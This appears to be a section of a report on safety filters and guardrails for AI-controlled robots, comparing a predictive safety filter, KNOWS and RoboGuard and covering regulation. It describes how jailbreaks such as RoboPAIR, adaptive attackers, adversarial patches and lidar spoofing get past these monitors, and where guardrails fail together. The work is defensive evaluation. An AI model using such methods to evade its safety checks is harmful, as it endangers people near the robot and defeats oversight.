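The filter in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* makes eight checks, including whether the robot could still brake safely after each movement. It takes 14 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, compared with 590 ms for the learned planner described earlier. The planner can't approve a movement that the filter has rejected.

The researchers ran 600 simulated episodes with each combination of filter and planner.

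| Protection | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| Full filter | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned planner | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Full filter and learned planner | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The 14 ms filter prevented more collisions than a planner that takes about 40 times as long. Adding the planner to the filter mainly helped the robot get stuck less often, and the difference between 4% and 3% could easily be chance. So a small computer was not much of a handicap for avoiding collisions. But nobody attacked the robot in these episodes, and the team has not yet tried the system on a real robot.

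KNOWS, a defence for robot arms controlled by a VLA, had less time to run (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Your Model Already Knows*). Its barrier function keeps the gripper away from every object except the one it is supposed to grasp. KNOWS identifies that object from the VLA's attention, internal values that indicate which parts of the image the model is using.

The whole KNOWS guardrail averaged 49.3 ms in a 50 ms cycle, including 28 ms to find the objects and their distances and 11.4 ms to calculate the corrected command. Some cycles would overrun unless the total time hardly varied. The test also used two powerful workstation graphics cards, one of them for the VLA alone, so KNOWS may not manage 20 cycles a second on a robot's own computer.

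With moving obstacles, the unprotected arm hit something in 76% of simulated episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacles only at the start reduced this to 71%, and KNOWS reduced it to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the filter that located them once did somewhat better than KNOWS, but the simulator had given that filter their exact positions.

More than a quarter of the episodes with moving obstacles still had a collision, although a barrier function is supposed to rule collisions out. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things. Errors in locating objects can also cause collisions. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier condition, and they describe the result as a practical margin, not a proof of safety. They did not test attacks, but an adversarial patch that misdirects the VLA's attention might also make the filter ignore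 an object the arm should avoid.

### RoboGuard's strong and weak results

A filter that uses only distances can't detect an order to block a fire exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which is designed to handle such orders. A language model receives the robot's map and a few general rules, such as not harming people, and turns them into precise conditions for the current surroundings, for example that the robot must never drive to the spot where somebody is standing. This model never receives the user's words, which makes it hard to jailbreak. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the conditions and replaces any plan that breaks one.

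The researchers prove that this program always enforces the conditions, so harmful plans get through only when the language model left out a condition or wrote a wrong one.

In simulation, the RoboPAIR jailbreak succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could read RoboGuard's conditions and reasoning while improving the jailbreak succeeded only 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, successful attacks fell from 35 out of 35 to none, and the robot completed all ten harmless tasks. With 35 attempts, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 10%.

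RoboGuard worked less well when its language model had to answer without reasoning step by step. In one set of tests, this raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The result fits the earlier finding that models judge text better with more computing.

Creating one attack took 5 to 12 times as many tokens as one RoboGuard check. Ravichandran and colleagues see this as an extra burden on attackers, but the robot has to check every plan, and an attacker may be able to reuse a successful jailbreak.

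RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks by more than 97% in its developers' simulation, but it did much worse in the independent household benchmark described earlier. There, it halved the hazard success rate when GPT-4o was the planner. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it reduced the rate from 42% to 24%, and Wang and colleagues report that it did not intervene in 93% of those attacks.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The robot in the original study mostly drove around and inspected things, so forbidding certain places was often enough to keep it safe. The household robot had more skills, and harmless actions could be dangerous in combination, as with the fork in the microwave. Some of RoboGuard's failures in the original study involved conditions on the order of actions, or objects with two uses, such as a hammer. Household tasks are likely to involve more of both.

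The original rules also closely matched the attacks. They covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, and the seven harmful behaviours included secret surveillance, hitting a person and entering a dangerous zone. RoboGuard did equally well with different rules in two other scenarios, but the researchers had again matched the rules to the dangers. The benchmark covered ten kinds of risk, and very general rules may not have produced the right conditions for all of them.

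The original study also counted successful jailbreaks, while the benchmark counted harmful outcomes in the simulator. When a plan was rejected, the original RoboGuard substituted a safe one, but the benchmark asked the planner for a new one, which gave a jailbroken planner another chance to cause harm. Nobody appears to have tested both set-ups on the same tasks, so how much each difference affected the results is unknown. The benchmark is the better guide to dangers that RoboGuard's designers did not prepare for.

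### False distances and needless stops

Simplex monitors and safety filters depend on accurate measurements. In the example of the robot and the wall, if a spoofed sensor reports 1.5 m when the wall is 0.5 m away, the filter allows the full 1 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. If the false readings continue, it will keep allowing that speed until the robot hits the wall.

The rover's monitor relies on a single lidar, a VLP-16, which was the only model in the spoofing tests described earlier on which attackers could arrange false points in a chosen shape. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for faulty sensors but did not build one. A bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor would need almost no computing, though a bumper would react only on contact. RoboGuard has a similar weakness, because its conditions are only as accurate as the robot's map.

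False readings can also trigger a needless stop, as the false wall did in the lidar tests. KNOWS stops the arm if no command satisfies all its conditions, so a few false objects around the gripper might stop it. On the rover, a person has to confirm each emergency stop before the neural network can drive again, so one brief false signal could put the rover out of service until somebody responds.

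Filters cause some needless stops even without an attacker. In the simulated episodes above, the full filter raised the share in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. To limit such delays, the robot first stops, then backs up to the last position from which it had a permitted movement, then looks for new movements, and calls for a human operator only if that fails. This would help after a brief false alarm, but not if an attacker keeps up the false signal.

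### Combining guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single mechanism can cover all these dangers. They propose two guardrails that every action must pass. A "decision gate" checks the meaning of the plan, and an "action gate", a safety filter, corrects each movement. Both should be separate from the model they check, so that engineers can test and replace them individually.

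The main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A semantic guardrail alone might reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan. A filter designed only to prevent collisions might let the robot pass 30 cm from the child. In the combined design, the robot sets a larger minimum distance, such as 1 m, because of the burn risk, and the filter enforces it while the robot takes another route and puts the pan down.

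This could suit a robot with a small computer. A slow model could judge that the pan is dangerous when the robot picks it up, and the fast filter could then apply the larger distance in every cycle. The robot would still need to track the child quickly and reliably.

Using two guardrails can also raise the rate of false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the decision gate should reject a plan only if the filter can't keep the required distance. While the gate is still working, the filter could make the robot move more cautiously.

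The two guardrails may also miss the same attacks. If each misses 20% of attacks independently, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 20% get through. Kim and colleagues warn that guardrails built on large models may share training data with the model they check. KNOWS goes against their advice more directly, because it takes part of its information from the VLA it checks.

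Kim and colleagues report no experiments. They make a good case that each kind of guardrail misses some dangers, but this doesn't prove that their arrangement is necessary or would withstand attack. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a similar existing system, in which one language model reviews another's plan and a barrier function corrects the movements.

### What the rules require

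Current rules generally don't require a separate safety computer, but they do require safety functions to keep working when other parts fail. For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, allows critical and less critical software to share a computer if the manufacturer can show that they don't interfere with each other. UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks but doesn't require an independent safety function. For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires reliable stop functions and includes cybersecurity requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses sabotage more directly by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It also requires an outside body to assess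 safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. None of these rules sets a single maximum latency for AI guardrails. The acceptable delay depends on the machine and its risks, as it does when calculating the delay allowed for light barriers around factory robots.
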